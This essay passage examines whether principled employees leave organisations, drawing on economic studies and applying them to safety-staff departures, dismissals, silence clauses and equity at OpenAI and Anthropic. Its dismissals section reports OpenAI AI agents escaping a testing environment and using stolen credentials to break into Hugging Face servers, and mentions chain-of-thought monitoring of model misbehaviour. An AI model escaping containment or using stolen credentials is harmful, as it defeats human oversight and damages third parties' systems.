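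Passengers might complain more to a dominant airline because it earns more from each of them and so has more reason to keep them happy, which makes complaining worthwhile. Gans and colleagues preferred this explanation to the alternative, that passengers with few other options complain more because they are stuck. Airlines' replies fit the preferred explanation. They answered over 20% of the tweets in a sample, and were most likely to answer people from markets they dominated or people who mentioned the frequent-flier programme. The researchers could see only public replies, so they may have missed much of what the airlines did. If they are right, complaining is more worthwhile when the firm would lose more if the person complaining left. For an employee, that loss depends on how hard she is to replace.

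### What happens to protest after people go

Rusbult's employees could still leave. Hirschman worried most about what happens once critics have gone, and the best evidence on that comes from emigration.

For most of East Germany's forty years, emigration to the West seemed to fit Hirschman's theory of exit and voice, since it removed people who might have led an opposition. Then in 1989 mass flight and mass demonstrations together brought down the government. Hirschman (1993), in *Exit, Voice, and the Fate of the German Democratic Republic*, re-examined the events, partly by interviewing participants. He credited Detlef Pollack, a sociologist in Leipzig, with pointing out that the events contradicted the theory in so far as it treated exit and voice as rivals. Some demonstrators shouted that they wanted out, while others shouted "we're staying here", which activists later told Hirschman meant,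 among other things, "you won't get rid of us". Pfaff (2006), in *Exit-Voice Dynamics and the Collapse of East Germany*, argues that the mass departures gave protesters a focal point.

East Germany is a single, unusual case because its citizens could move to a richer country that spoke their language and accepted them as its own. *Exit, Voice, and Political Change* (Karadja and Prawitz 2019) compares many Swedish districts to study how nineteenth-century emigration to the United States affected the places that emigrants left. Because poverty or unrest might cause both emigration and protest, the study relies on severe frosts in the 1860s, which drove more people abroad from districts where travel to a port was cheap. Later emigrants tended to follow earlier ones, so a few bad harvests affected emigration for decades.

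Karadja and Prawitz found that districts that lost more people for this reason later had more labour movement members, more strike participation, higher election turnout and higher welfare spending. Uppsala University's *Emigration also affects those who stay behind* suggests this may be because workers with contacts in America could threaten to join them, which strengthened their position against employers and made it easier to risk organising. If so, emigration gave those who stayed a stronger voice partly because they could still leave.

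The finding is disputed, so the Swedish case is suggestive at best. In a comment on *Exit, Voice and Political Change*, Pettersson-Lidbom (2022) reported that the results do not hold up with more suitable control variables, a better measure of emigration and valid statistical inference. In a 2022 draft of the comment, he also objected that the method did not account for migration within Sweden. Karadja and Prawitz (2020) had responded to an earlier version in *A response to Pettersson-Lidbom*, arguing that his reasoning about errors in the emigration figures contradicted the results of his own test.

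Research on Germany suggests the opposite. More than a million Germans left for the United States in the five years after the failed revolutions of 1848. The study *Exit and Voice* found that places with more emigration between 1848 and 1854 later gave a larger share of their votes to the Nazi Party. One standard deviation more emigration was associated with a Nazi vote share 0.1 to 0.3 standard deviations higher. Earlier and later waves, which had economic motives, had no comparable effect. Eighty years is a long time for such an effect to last, though, and the places that revolutionaries left may have differed in other ways.

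If both findings are right, why people leave may matter more than how many leave. The Swedes left because of bad harvests and cheap travel, whereas many of the Germans left because their revolution had failed, and they took their politics with them. A wave of researchers leaving for better pay might strengthen the position of colleagues who could do the same, while resignations by the people who care most about safety would be more like the German emigration after 1848.

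### Resignation as a signal

A departing critic can still influence people outside the firm. Anyone can complain with little to lose, so a complaint reveals little about how strongly a person feels. A critic who resigns may give up a salary, unvested shares or a position she spent years reaching, which few people would do over a minor irritation. Economists call this a costly signal, and it is credible because people who don't mean it would be unwilling to give up so much.

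Outsiders usually see only that someone has left, though, and not why. Suppose 10% of safety staff leave any firm each year for ordinary reasons, and another 15% leave if the firm has stopped taking safety seriously. An outsider who thought there was a 20% chance that a firm had done so should raise that to about 38% on learning that a particular employee had quit. Now suppose that only 1% of safety staff at an ordinary firm resign at great personal cost and publicly blame its safety record, compared with 11% at a firm that has stopped caring. One resignation of that kind should raise the 20% to about 73%. (The percentages are invented.)

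Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, treated the resignations of Sutskever, Leike, Kokotajlo and their colleague Cullen O'Keefe as a signal of this kind. He reasoned that because OpenAI had advantages for safety research, people worried about AI risk would leave only if the company had clearly abandoned its commitment to safety. He also cited Leike's complaint that the superalignment team had been "struggling for compute", although OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power.

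Salib considered the innocent explanation that the team was no longer needed and its leaders were trying to stay relevant. He found that implausible because Sutskever and Leike could have moved to equally prestigious work on making AI more capable without leaving OpenAI. Sutskever was its chief scientist, and Leike had helped invent the method of training chatbots on human feedback. Another innocent explanation was that people inside the company had honestly come to disagree about the danger. Salib argued that it was still reckless to disband the team ten months after setting it up, while its own experts were unconvinced.

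His argument that the people who left were sincere is persuasive, but it overstates how much they gave up. Leike joined Anthropic later the same month to continue similar safety research. A worried researcher might also move because a rival has become a slightly better place to work, which is a much weaker criticism than saying that OpenAI had abandoned safety. Even a resignation that involves great sacrifice proves only that the person believes what she says. Leike's remark about computing power is useful because OpenAI's records could confirm or refute it.

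### The bargaining power of scarce researchers

If critics have the most influence when their employer most needs to keep them, leading AI researchers should have a great deal. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report from October, described a small group of them challenging executives at OpenAI and other companies. The year before, competition for staff had pushed the largest pay packages into the hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives had to prioritise safety and embrace regulation if they wanted to keep their best researchers.

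She reported that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, had dropped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised. Employees also said they had helped move the company from resisting regulation towards working with state lawmakers. OpenAI had recently backed an Illinois transparency bill and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits.

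An OpenAI spokesperson gave Curi a different account, welcoming internal debate but saying that the company's policy positions were ultimately driven by "what we're seeing in our own technology" and how fast its capabilities were advancing. Executives also had other reasons to change course. The public had turned against AI, safety incidents had drawn scrutiny, and companies that expected some regulation anyway wanted to shape it. Researchers' objections may have caused the change or only hastened one that was already coming. The donation is the best candidate for direct influence, because the researchers had criticised that particular group, but the order of events alone doesn't establish why Brockman changed his mind.

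People who dealt with OpenAI in Washington thought its researchers had influence. A source close to the administration complained that they had "neutered" the company as a leader on policy, although a White House official called it an incredible partner. Researchers had also complicated Anthropic's attempt to reach a deal with the Pentagon. At Anthropic, as in Leipzig, an exit gave those who stayed an occasion to speak. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and publicly attacked the company's safety practices, several remaining colleagues endorsed his concerns.

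This power comes from scarce skills, which a principled employee may not have. A policy analyst with strong convictions, for example, may have no leverage over her employer. A brilliant researcher who cares little about safety may have plenty and use it to get more pay. Even sought-after staff have limited power. The day before Curi's report appeared, OpenAI dismissed three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Once a researcher has resigned, the company no longer has to make concessions to keep her, though her former colleagues may gain some leverage if managers now believe they would leave too.

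## Evidence from other occupations on sorting by conscience

Hirschman assumed that the people who care most about quality leave first, and the threshold model relies on the same assumption about the most principled people. Economists have tested whether workers sort themselves by their morals, though mostly outside technology. They know more about who takes objectionable work than about who quits it, because researchers can test students before they choose a career but can rarely test employees before they resign.

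### The moral wage premium

The idea of a moral wage premium goes back at least to Adam Smith, who argued in 1776 that public disapproval helped explain the "exorbitant rewards" of actors and opera singers. He expected their pay to fall if public opinion changed.

The Cornell economist Robert Frank tried to measure this reluctance in *What Price the Moral High Ground?* (1996). He asked students to choose between similar jobs at employers with different reputations, such as writing advertisements for the American Cancer Society or for Camel cigarettes. Most preferred the charity and wanted thousands of dollars more a year to take the Camel job instead. He also found higher pay in professions and firms that people considered less socially responsible.

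Frank's students may have overstated their scruples because the jobs were hypothetical, but salary data are consistent with his results. *The price of morals* used a 1998 salary survey of American business economists and found that those in sectors with middling or low ratings for moral satisfaction earned more than those in sectors with high ratings.

Schneider, Brun and Weber (2024), in *Sorting and wage premiums in immoral work*, looked for the premium across the Swiss economy. They had people rate industries such as weapons, tobacco, lending, construction and restaurants from very moral to very immoral, then compared the ratings with 33,000 to 48,000 wage records from 2010 to 2016. After adjusting for age, experience, managerial duties and other characteristics, they found that an industry rated one standard deviation more immoral paid 7% to 15% more per hour, depending on which industries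 they included and who rated them. Arms makers and banks differ from restaurants in many other ways, though, so part of the premium may compensate workers for something the records don't include.

A wage premium also reveals less than one might expect about how many people have scruples. In Schneider and colleagues' model, a worker takes a job if

w − c − θ·I ≥ u

where w is the wage, c the cost of effort, I how immoral the work seems, u the value of her best alternative and θ her concern about doing immoral work. The employer has to pay enough to attract the most reluctant person it needs, and everyone else gets the same wage.

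Suppose 100 people could do a job, their θ is evenly spread from 0 to 1, and the work is bad enough that I is $50,000. An employer that needs 20 of them must pay a premium of $10,000, and its recruits have an average θ of 0.1. If it needs 60, the premium rises to $30,000 and the average θ to 0.3. Even recruits with no scruples then receive the $30,000. A firm with a bad reputation can therefore pay a low premium if it stays small and hires people who hardly mind the work, but to grow it must pay more and hire people with stronger objections.

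### Refusing harmful work in the laboratory

Schneider and colleagues also set up small labour markets in Zurich, where they could change only the morality of a job. Their 240 participants first played a dice game in which they could earn more by lying about a roll, at the possible expense of another player and of a UNICEF fund for treating children with malaria. About 27% lied for gain. Nearly all the rest told the truth throughout.

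Participants then competed in groups of six, over 15 rounds, for work as advisers. An adviser wrote a recommendation to a client, who had to pick one of ten options without knowing what any of them did. Nine options earned the client one Swiss franc (about a dollar) and paid for a child's treatment. The tenth earned the client nothing and took a treatment away. In some markets the job was to recommend one of the good options, and in others it was to recommend the bad one while assuring the client that it would save the most children and pay the most.

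Almost everyone applied for the harmless job, but the honest participants applied for the harmful one in only 62% of rounds, compared with 91% for the liars. The liars were also 27 percentage points more likely to be working in any round. Applicants could ask for up to 50 francs, so those who didn't apply gave up the chance to ask for about 17 times the going rate for harmless advice. On average, the harmful job paid 2.58 francs more than the harmless one, nearly double the wage. The gap between the honest participants and the liars grew over the 15 rounds, although the honest participants could see how much the others were earning.

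Staying out of this market could prevent some harm, because a firm that failed to hire an adviser sent its client no advice. In a second experiment, with 354 participants, refusing the objectionable job prevented no harm, because simulated workers did it if nobody else would. The job required sending Americans a false statement about how many children die from gun violence and moving donations from a gun-safety charity to the National Rifle Association. Few participants considered such transfers ethical. Those who took the job could give up 0.2 francs to make the transfer smaller, which the simulated workers never did, so anyone who cared only about results had good reason to apply.

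| Job | Honest participants applying | Liars applying |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: harmful advice | 62% | 91% |
| Second experiment: false statement, money to the gun lobby | 79% | 97% |
| Second experiment: true statement, money to gun safety | 96% | 98% |
| Second experiment: neutral task | 98% | 97% |

The honest participants were still reluctant to take the objectionable job, even though it paid about half a franc more than the others, which paid roughly 0.60 francs in the later rounds. One participant asked to leave the session and gave up substantial earnings, knowing that this would have no effect on the donations. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people want to avoid personal involvement in immoral work, whether or not their involvement makes a difference. Despite their reluctance to do the objectionable job, the honest participants were no keener than the liars on the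 job that did good.

In the second experiment, across the harmful and beneficial jobs, honest workers gave up money to take the more ethical action 40% of the time, and liars did so 16% of the time. Losing honest workers should therefore make a firm's conduct worse, but only slightly in this case. Honest people made up 46% of the participants and, at the employment rates in the objectionable market, about 37% of those hired. At the same 40% and 16% rates, that change would reduce the share of workers who chose the more ethical action from about 27% to 25%.

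The objectionable job had fewer scrupulous workers, but its workers took the costly ethical action about 34% of the time, compared with 17% in the beneficial job. Schneider and colleagues had predicted the reverse. Higher wages may have outweighed the effect of sorting by making generosity easier to afford. After the researchers adjusted for wages, the gap shrank from 17 to 10 percentage points and was no longer statistically significant. People in the objectionable job may also have wanted to make amends, while those in the beneficial job may have felt they had already done their share.

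### Honesty and government jobs in India and Denmark

Two studies found that dishonest students were more likely than honest ones to want government jobs in one country, but less likely in another. Both measured honesty by giving students many chances to cheat at dice in private. The researchers could not prove that a student had lied about any particular roll, but they could tell when someone's reported rolls were implausibly lucky overall.

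In *Dishonesty and Selection into Public Service*, Hanna and Wang (2017) had 669 final-year students in Bangalore, India, roll a die 42 times and report the results, with more money for higher numbers. About a third of the students reported totals that an honest player would reach no more than 1% of the time. Students with above-median totals were 6.3 percentage points more likely to want a government job. That estimate is only marginally significant, but an estimate using the full range of scores was clearer. Students who kept more money for themselves instead of giving it to charity also preferred government work.

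Hanna and Wang then tested whether cheating at dice predicted conduct at work. They gave the same task to 165 government nurses, paying them in sweets because public employees could not be paid in cash, and compared the scores with attendance records from unannounced visits. Nurses who reported above-median totals were about 7 percentage points more likely to be absent when they should have been at work.

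*Sustaining Honesty in Public Service* (Barfort, Harmon and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 862 students of law, economics and political science at the University of Copenhagen. In each of 40 rounds, the students thought of a number, watched a die roll on a screen and reported whether they had guessed correctly. An honest player should be right about one time in six, so a student who claimed 20 correct guesses had probably lied in about 40% of the rounds. Students who ranked public administration among their top two careers cheated in 36% of rounds, compared with 46% for the others.

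Pay accounts for some of the difference between the countries. Danish graduates in these fields start on about 5,000 kroner (roughly $830) a month less in government than in private firms, while governments in many developing countries pay more than private employers. The Danish students who cheated more also tended to care more about pay and to give less to charity. These two traits accounted for 30% of the link between honesty and wanting a public career.

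Barfort and colleagues also asked the students which sector they would choose at different pay levels. When the private job paid 20,000 kroner a month more, those who chose it cheated 12 percentage points more than those who chose the public one. At the actual pay gap, the difference was 9 points. The difference reversed once the public job paid at least 10,000 kroner more. Estimates for the most extreme pay gaps are imprecise because few students chose the lower-paid job.

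A job's reputation may matter as well. Suppose private firms pay every graduate 100 and the government pays 90. An honest graduate values public service at 15 and a dishonest one doesn't value it at all. If bribes are rare and worth only 2 to an official who takes them, the government job is worth 105 to the honest graduate and 92 to the dishonest one, so only the honest one applies. Now suppose that bribes are worth 30, and that working among corrupt colleagues cuts the value of public service to the honest graduate from 15 to 5. The job is then worth 95 to her and 120 to the dishonest graduate, and only he applies. (The numbers are invented.)

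Either pattern could sustain itself, because each group of recruits helps create the reputation that attracts the next. Barfort and colleagues suggest that Denmark may benefit from such a cycle, but their survey could not test the idea because it did not vary how corrupt the students thought the government was. The samples also differed, since most of the Indian students were studying commerce, while the Danes were in the fields that supply most of the state's administrators.

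The comparison means that one can't infer who will join a technology firm from the nature of the work alone. The same occupation attracted different people depending on what it paid and what they expected to find in it. A scandal could change those expectations, although the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Schneider and colleagues cite recruiters who said that Facebook struggled to hire top talent after the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

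### Civil servants under a new president

A change of president is one of the better tests of whether employees leave when they disagree with their employer, because it changes an agency's direction on a known date but leaves most of its staff in place. In *Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the US Federal Government*, Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis (2021) followed more than three million federal employees from 1988 to 2011, excluding political appointees, who normally leave with the president.

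Most career staff stayed. About 6% of all employees left in an average year, and the arrival of a new president made little difference to the total. The exception was the Senior Executive Service, the career managers who work most closely with political appointees. About 8% of them left in an average year, and the rate rose by 1.6 percentage points in a new president's first year, or about 110 additional departures. Among supervisors in general, the rise was only 0.2 points.

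Departures were also somewhat higher in agencies whose mission clashed with the president's politics, such as a liberal agency under a Republican. Bolton and colleagues estimated that a change of president, the new president's policy priorities and this ideological distance could together raise turnover among senior executives by nearly a third in some agencies. Starting from 8% a year, turnover would rise to between 10% and 11%.

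Their explanation uses an idea similar to the threshold model's belief in reform, k. A senior official values her influence over policy as well as her salary, and a new administration that distrusts her may stop consulting her, whereas a junior official has little influence to lose. Staff were also less likely to leave agencies whose work featured in the president's State of the Union address, perhaps because they saw a chance to shape new policy or protect what they had achieved.

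Bolton and colleagues found signs that when top posts became vacant after an election, executives one level down stayed longer in the hope of promotion. A departure can therefore work against unravelling by giving the next person a reason to stay, even if she shares the views of the person who left. The threshold model does not include promotions, so it does not account for this effect.

However, Bolton and colleagues measured the politics of agencies, not of the people in them, so they could not show that the executives who disagreed most were the ones who left. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu, in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, measured individuals' politics by linking federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. They found no political cycles in civil service turnover, and at any given time a sizeable share of officials differed politically from their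 leaders. The two results are compatible if the effect is confined to a few senior people. Together they suggest that people usually don't quit over disagreement with an employer, even on matters they care about deeply.

Political disagreement differs from conscientious objection. A conservative who works for a liberal administration may think its policies mistaken without thinking it wrong to carry them out. Many civil servants also believe they have a duty to serve whichever government the voters choose, and employees of a private company have no comparable duty to their employer.

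### Financial advisers with misconduct records

Employers sort people too. In *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct*, Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) compiled the disciplinary records of every financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015, about 1.2 million people. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was more than 15%. A third of those with a record had offended more than once. In an early version of the study, they reported that past offenders were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

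About half of the advisers who committed misconduct lost their jobs, and 44% of those found another in the industry, generally within a year. Out of 100 offenders, roughly 50 kept their jobs, 22 moved to another firm, and 28 left the industry or were still out of work. The firms that hired the dismissed advisers had more misconduct on their records and paid less. Strict firms improved their staff partly by dismissing offenders whom lenient firms then hired.

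Lenient firms survived competition. Egan and colleagues argue that some firms specialise in customers who don't know how to check an adviser's record, while others use a clean reputation to attract customers who do. Misconduct was most common at firms that served the general public, and in counties with high incomes, many elderly residents and low education levels. Much as in Akerlof's car market, bad quality survived where buyers could not recognise it, although here the information was public.

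The lower pay at these firms can be consistent with a moral wage premium, because the advisers were in a different position from Schneider and colleagues' honest participants, who could refuse a job that would have tainted them. An adviser with a misconduct record is already tainted and has few other offers, so a lenient firm can hire him for less pay.

The research by Egan and colleagues on advisers is the clearest evidence that firms in one industry can differ persistently in the integrity of their staff. The sorting they traced began when firms dismissed offenders, so it doesn't show that honest advisers left dishonest firms.

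### How far this applies to AI companies

Pay at the leading AI companies is far higher than in any of these settings. If the Swiss premium of 7% to 15% applied to a salary of $500,000, it would be between $37,000 and $74,000. A company that outbids other employers by $100,000 would cover that, so people with ordinary scruples would stay. People like the honest participants who would not give harmful advice for 17 times the normal wage would presumably still leave, so high pay should narrow the group that leaves to those with the strongest objections.

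High pay may also change who applies. The threshold model, in which higher pay could keep principled staff from leaving, assumes that everyone values money equally. The Danish students who cheated most also cared most about pay, and higher public salaries would have drawn more of them into government. A company that raises salaries to keep its principled staff might therefore also attract less principled applicants. However, cheating at dice for a few kroner is a rough measure of character and little evidence of whether someone would give up a career over conscience.

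A bigger difference is that people disagree about whether AI companies are doing anything wrong. Schneider and colleagues chose tasks that nearly all their participants would recognise as harmful, so whether someone refused depended mainly on how much she minded. An AI researcher with very strong principles may think her company's work is good for the world and so have no reason to leave.

Suppose half of a company's 100 employees are principled enough to quit over harmful work, and 20% of each half believe the company's work is harmful. Ten people leave. The principled share of the remaining staff falls from 50% to 44%, while the share who believe the work is harmful falls from 20% to 11%. The 40 principled employees who stay do not believe the work is harmful. If everyone had believed it was, all 50 principled employees would have left. When the moral question is disputed, departures change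 the range of opinion in a company more than they change its staff's willingness to act on principle.

Many safety staff also believe that their presence reduces harm. The second Zurich experiment suggests that this belief does not fully overcome people's reluctance to be involved, but its honest participants still applied for the objectionable job in 79% of rounds. Those participants would have had to do the harm themselves in order to limit it. A safety researcher can instead test for dangers in a system that other people built, so she should find it easier to stay than they found it to apply.

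The federal executives are probably a better guide to when she would stop believing it. More of them left when a new administration was likely to cut them out of decisions, but even then more than four-fifths stayed each year. Safety researchers with recent experience at a leading company can usually find another well-paid job more easily than a career official can, so a similar loss of influence would probably drive out a larger share of them.

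## How employers and the law change who leaves

In the threshold model, an employee compares staying with leaving and takes the better option. In practice, her employer has already shaped both options. It decides whom to dismiss, what a leaver forfeits, what she may say afterwards and how long she must wait for part of her pay. Legislators and outside evaluators also affect the comparison. Any of these groups can make it easier to speak up, make it easier to leave or make safety depend less on who stays, but a change that helps in one way may do harm in another.

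### Dismissal

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three of its safety staff, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Wang helped lead work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Korbak and Balesni studied whether people can catch a model misbehaving by reading its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. All three had argued in a 2025 paper that this method was useful but fragile.

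The dismissals followed a tense summer. In July, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a testing environment. The agents had used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, to investigate. Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, and Balesni also worked on the investigation. On 1 September, the news site The Information published an article about OpenAI's Astra model, whose design reportedly improved performance but made the model's reasoning harder for people to see.

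OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which drew on reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says that OpenAI's security team called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. It also reports that the company suspected them of passing details of model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher, and that some of the three had set their messages to disappear. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) notes that OpenAI considered Signal unapproved but said its use was not the only reason for the dismissals.

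OpenAI publicly explained the dismissals only in general terms. A spokesperson told CBS News that the three had handled sensitive information outside company procedures and broken "the trust essential to our work" (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). On 9 October, OpenAI called this a significant breach of trust and said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The company also claimed to have found a pattern of misconduct involving several violations (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident.

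The day before that statement, Korbak, Wang and Balesni gave their side in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. They denied being the source of the Astra article and said it had undermined their attempt to get companies to agree to limits on models that nobody can monitor. They wrote that Balesni had checked with his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material, and that he understood that senior people supported his work. Korbak wrote separately that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for the way he communicated with METR.

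Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her that access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She said she then opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

The main disagreement is about what the rules allowed. OpenAI called its policies clear, but Korbak and colleagues wrote that the company was still working out its policies for an unprecedented investigation. OpenAI has not publicly described the conduct or the information at issue, so outsiders can't tell who is right. The company had reason to worry about secrecy, because authorities had arrested one of its engineers a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

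Even if OpenAI's account is correct, the case shows that dismissal, which the threshold model leaves out, can remove people who would not have resigned. All three wanted to stay. They wrote that the company's mission had been central to their lives and that they were proud of their work there. In the model, people with strong principles and a strong belief in reform don't resign, so a count of resignations would not include those who were dismissed.

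A secrecy rule that applies to everyone can still affect safety staff most. A researcher who works with outside evaluators has to judge every week what she may share, so she has more chances to break the rule than an engineer who never speaks to anyone outside the company. Strict enforcement would then remove more safety staff than engineers, even if managers had no wish to punish critics.

Korbak and colleagues also claimed that the dismissals, and what OpenAI said about them, had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an interest in the dispute, but unclear rules would plausibly have this effect. Suppose a researcher would lose $2 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her, and she thinks each conversation with an outside evaluator carries a 1% risk of dismissal. Her expected loss from each conversation is $20,000, however useful the conversation might be. If the company told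 her exactly which conversations it allowed, she could have those without risking her shares. The letter asked OpenAI for such rules.

OpenAI had already dismissed two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* identified them as Leopold Aschenbrenner, a member of the superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov, who had spent some time in safety work. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also said the company told him it had fired him rather than warned him because of a memo he wrote about its security. OpenAI said his security concerns did not lead to his departure.

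OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice president and safety executive, in early January 2026 after a leave of absence, in a case that did not involve leaks. The news came out in February. Tech Brew's *One exit after another* noted that she had opposed a planned mode for adult conversations in ChatGPT and raised concerns about safeguards against child exploitation. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male employee and that her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. She told The Wall Street Journal that the allegation was "absolutely false", as Landymore reported for Futurism.

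Such disputes are hard to settle from outside, as they were when Google parted with Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who led its ethical AI team. A person may object to a product and also break a rule, and a manager may have more than one motive. Counting cases doesn't help much either. Between April 2024 and October 2026, OpenAI is known to have dismissed at least six people who had worked on safety. If, to use invented figures, it had 200 such people and dismissed 1% of its staff each year for ordinary misconduct, it would dismiss about five of them in that time. Journalists rarely report the dismissal of an ordinary engineer for mishandling documents, so a fair test would use personnel records to compare employees who had objected to something with similar employees who hadn't.

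### Exit terms and the public record

Until May 2024, OpenAI gave departing employees a strong reason to keep quiet. Part of their pay came as units that entitled them to a share of the company's profits, which they earned over time by staying. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, in an agreement that also barred them from revealing that the promise existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the promise, could lose even the units they had already earned.

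OpenAI also controlled the occasional sales in which staff could cash in their units, and it could exclude former employees from them. Leavers who kept their units might therefore still have worried about being able to sell them. Companies often pay departing staff extra for their silence, but OpenAI had put at risk pay that people had already earned.

Kokotajlo refused to sign, even though he expected to lose equity that made up about 85% of his family's net worth. Such a sacrifice makes a resignation believable, but most people would find it hard to make, especially with children or a mortgage.

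OpenAI changed its terms soon after Piper's report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by the provision and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Later in May, the company told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from their promise not to criticise it, unless the company had made the same promise to them. In June, it said former and current employees could take part in share sales on the same terms. Anthropic had used similar clauses in some severance agreements. In July, Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, said the company was removing them and would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

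These changes made it easier to leave and much easier to speak out afterwards. Former employees still had to keep technical secrets, so they could criticise a decision more freely than they could publish supporting evidence.

A silence clause distorts the public record because it hides many of the people who left over safety, and the few who speak despite it are probably the most committed. In the table's invented example, 100 people leave a company, 40 of them over safety.

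| | Everyone who left over safety | Public critics with a silence clause | Public critics without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with strong objections | 10 | 5 | 8 |
| People with moderate objections | 30 | 1 | 12 |
| Total | 40 | 6 | 20 |
| Share with strong objections | 25% | 83% | 40% |

With the clause in force, an outsider who counts critics finds six among 100 leavers and may conclude that safety was a minor reason for leaving. The outsider would also think that nearly all those who left over safety were fervent objectors, although three-quarters of them had moderate views. Both mistakes affect how the outsider would judge the claim that principled employees leave first.

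Dropping the clause also makes departures harder to compare over time. In the example, the number of critics rises from six to 20 although the company behaves as before. This may explain some of the increase in public criticism of OpenAI after May 2024. William Saunders, another member of the superalignment team, resigned that February and answered "no comment" when asked why. By the summer he was publicly comparing the company's path to the Titanic's, so his earlier silence could not be taken as evidence that he was content.

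### Shares, a stock listing and sudden wealth

Employees who have kept their right to vested shares still have a reason to stay until the rest vest. Suppose a researcher receives $2 million in shares that vest evenly over four years. If she leaves after two years, she gives up shares worth $1 million at the original price, or $3 million if the price has tripled. Leaving therefore costs her more as the share price rises.

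Unvested shares raise w, the pay advantage in the threshold model, until they vest. Employees who value the shares more than acting on their objections stay, and others wait until the next vesting date to leave. A resignation may therefore come months after the decision that provoked it, so researchers who look only at the weeks after a scandal would miss some resignations.

The prospect of a stock listing attracts staff as well as retaining them. Axios reported in August 2026 (*AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*) that some researchers wanted shares in Anthropic or OpenAI before either company listed. Some also feared that AI would eventually do more of their work and weaken their bargaining power. A researcher who expects only a few more years of very high pay has an extra reason to put off acting on principle when it would cost them money.

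One unnamed source told Axios that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had expressed concern about new recruits coming for the money rather than the mission. This account doesn't establish that recruits had changed, but it fits the Danish evidence that higher pay attracts less honest applicants.

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026 at $83 each, in what the Associated Press called the biggest initial public offering ever. By 4 December they were trading about 45% higher, Fortune reported. Employees usually can't sell all their shares right after a listing, because companies and their banks commonly impose a lock-up, typically 180 days, during which existing shareholders may not sell. A lock-up of that length would keep Anthropic's staff from selling until mid-May 2027. Some companies release shares in stages instead.

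Unlike vesting, a lock-up gives an employee no direct reason to stay. She usually forfeits her unvested shares if she resigns, but a lock-up normally applies to vested shares whether or not she still works at the firm. It does delay the day when she can sell them and live on the proceeds.

Once an employee can sell her shares, the same salary gives her less reason to stay. Suppose people care about proportional gains in income, so that a rise from $400,000 to $500,000 matters as much as one from $800,000 to $1 million. A researcher who earns $500,000 and could earn $400,000 elsewhere gains 25% by staying. If she sells shares and then draws $800,000 a year from her investments, her total income is $1.3 million if she stays and $1.2 million if she leaves. Staying now gains her only about 8%, so the pay advantage matters a little over a third as much as it did before.

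In the threshold model, that would lower w from 0.5 to about 0.18. If b is 1 and no one believes in reform, a firm that had kept everyone would lose about 64% of its staff without changing its conduct or salaries. A real firm would lose far fewer, because many employees think their work does good and hold new, unvested shares.

The wealth is also unevenly distributed. Early employees usually hold the most vested shares, and those who joined before the company was valuable are more likely to have come for its mission. Later recruits have more unvested shares. A listing could therefore make it easier for the people who care most about the mission to leave, while giving the people Amodei worried about a reason to stay. On the other hand, wealth makes it safer to speak up, because a rich employee can afford to lose her job. She may stay and object, and a company that values her skill would then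 have to persuade her with something other than money.

A wave of resignations after a lock-up ends would be poor evidence of conscience, since wealth also frees people to retire or start companies. Even when conscience is not the issue, very high pay does not reliably keep people. Axios described researchers who left Meta soon after it had hired them at great expense, some of them for OpenAI. Top researchers told reporters that they also cared about computing power, influence over what a company built and freedom to choose their own approach.

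Shares can make former employees more cautious too. Someone who still holds $5 million in shares loses $50,000 if her criticism lowers the price by 1%. This gives her a reason to stay quiet, though a weaker one than OpenAI's old agreements, which threatened to take a critic's equity away.

### What whistleblower law protects

Whistleblower laws make speaking up less risky by banning punishment for certain reports. They give AI staff limited protection because most cover reports of lawbreaking, and a company can do something dangerous that no law forbids. Former OpenAI employees made this complaint in an open letter in June 2024. The Verge's *Former OpenAI employees say whistleblower protection on AI safety is not enough* reported their claim that AI companies had retaliated against people who raised safety concerns.

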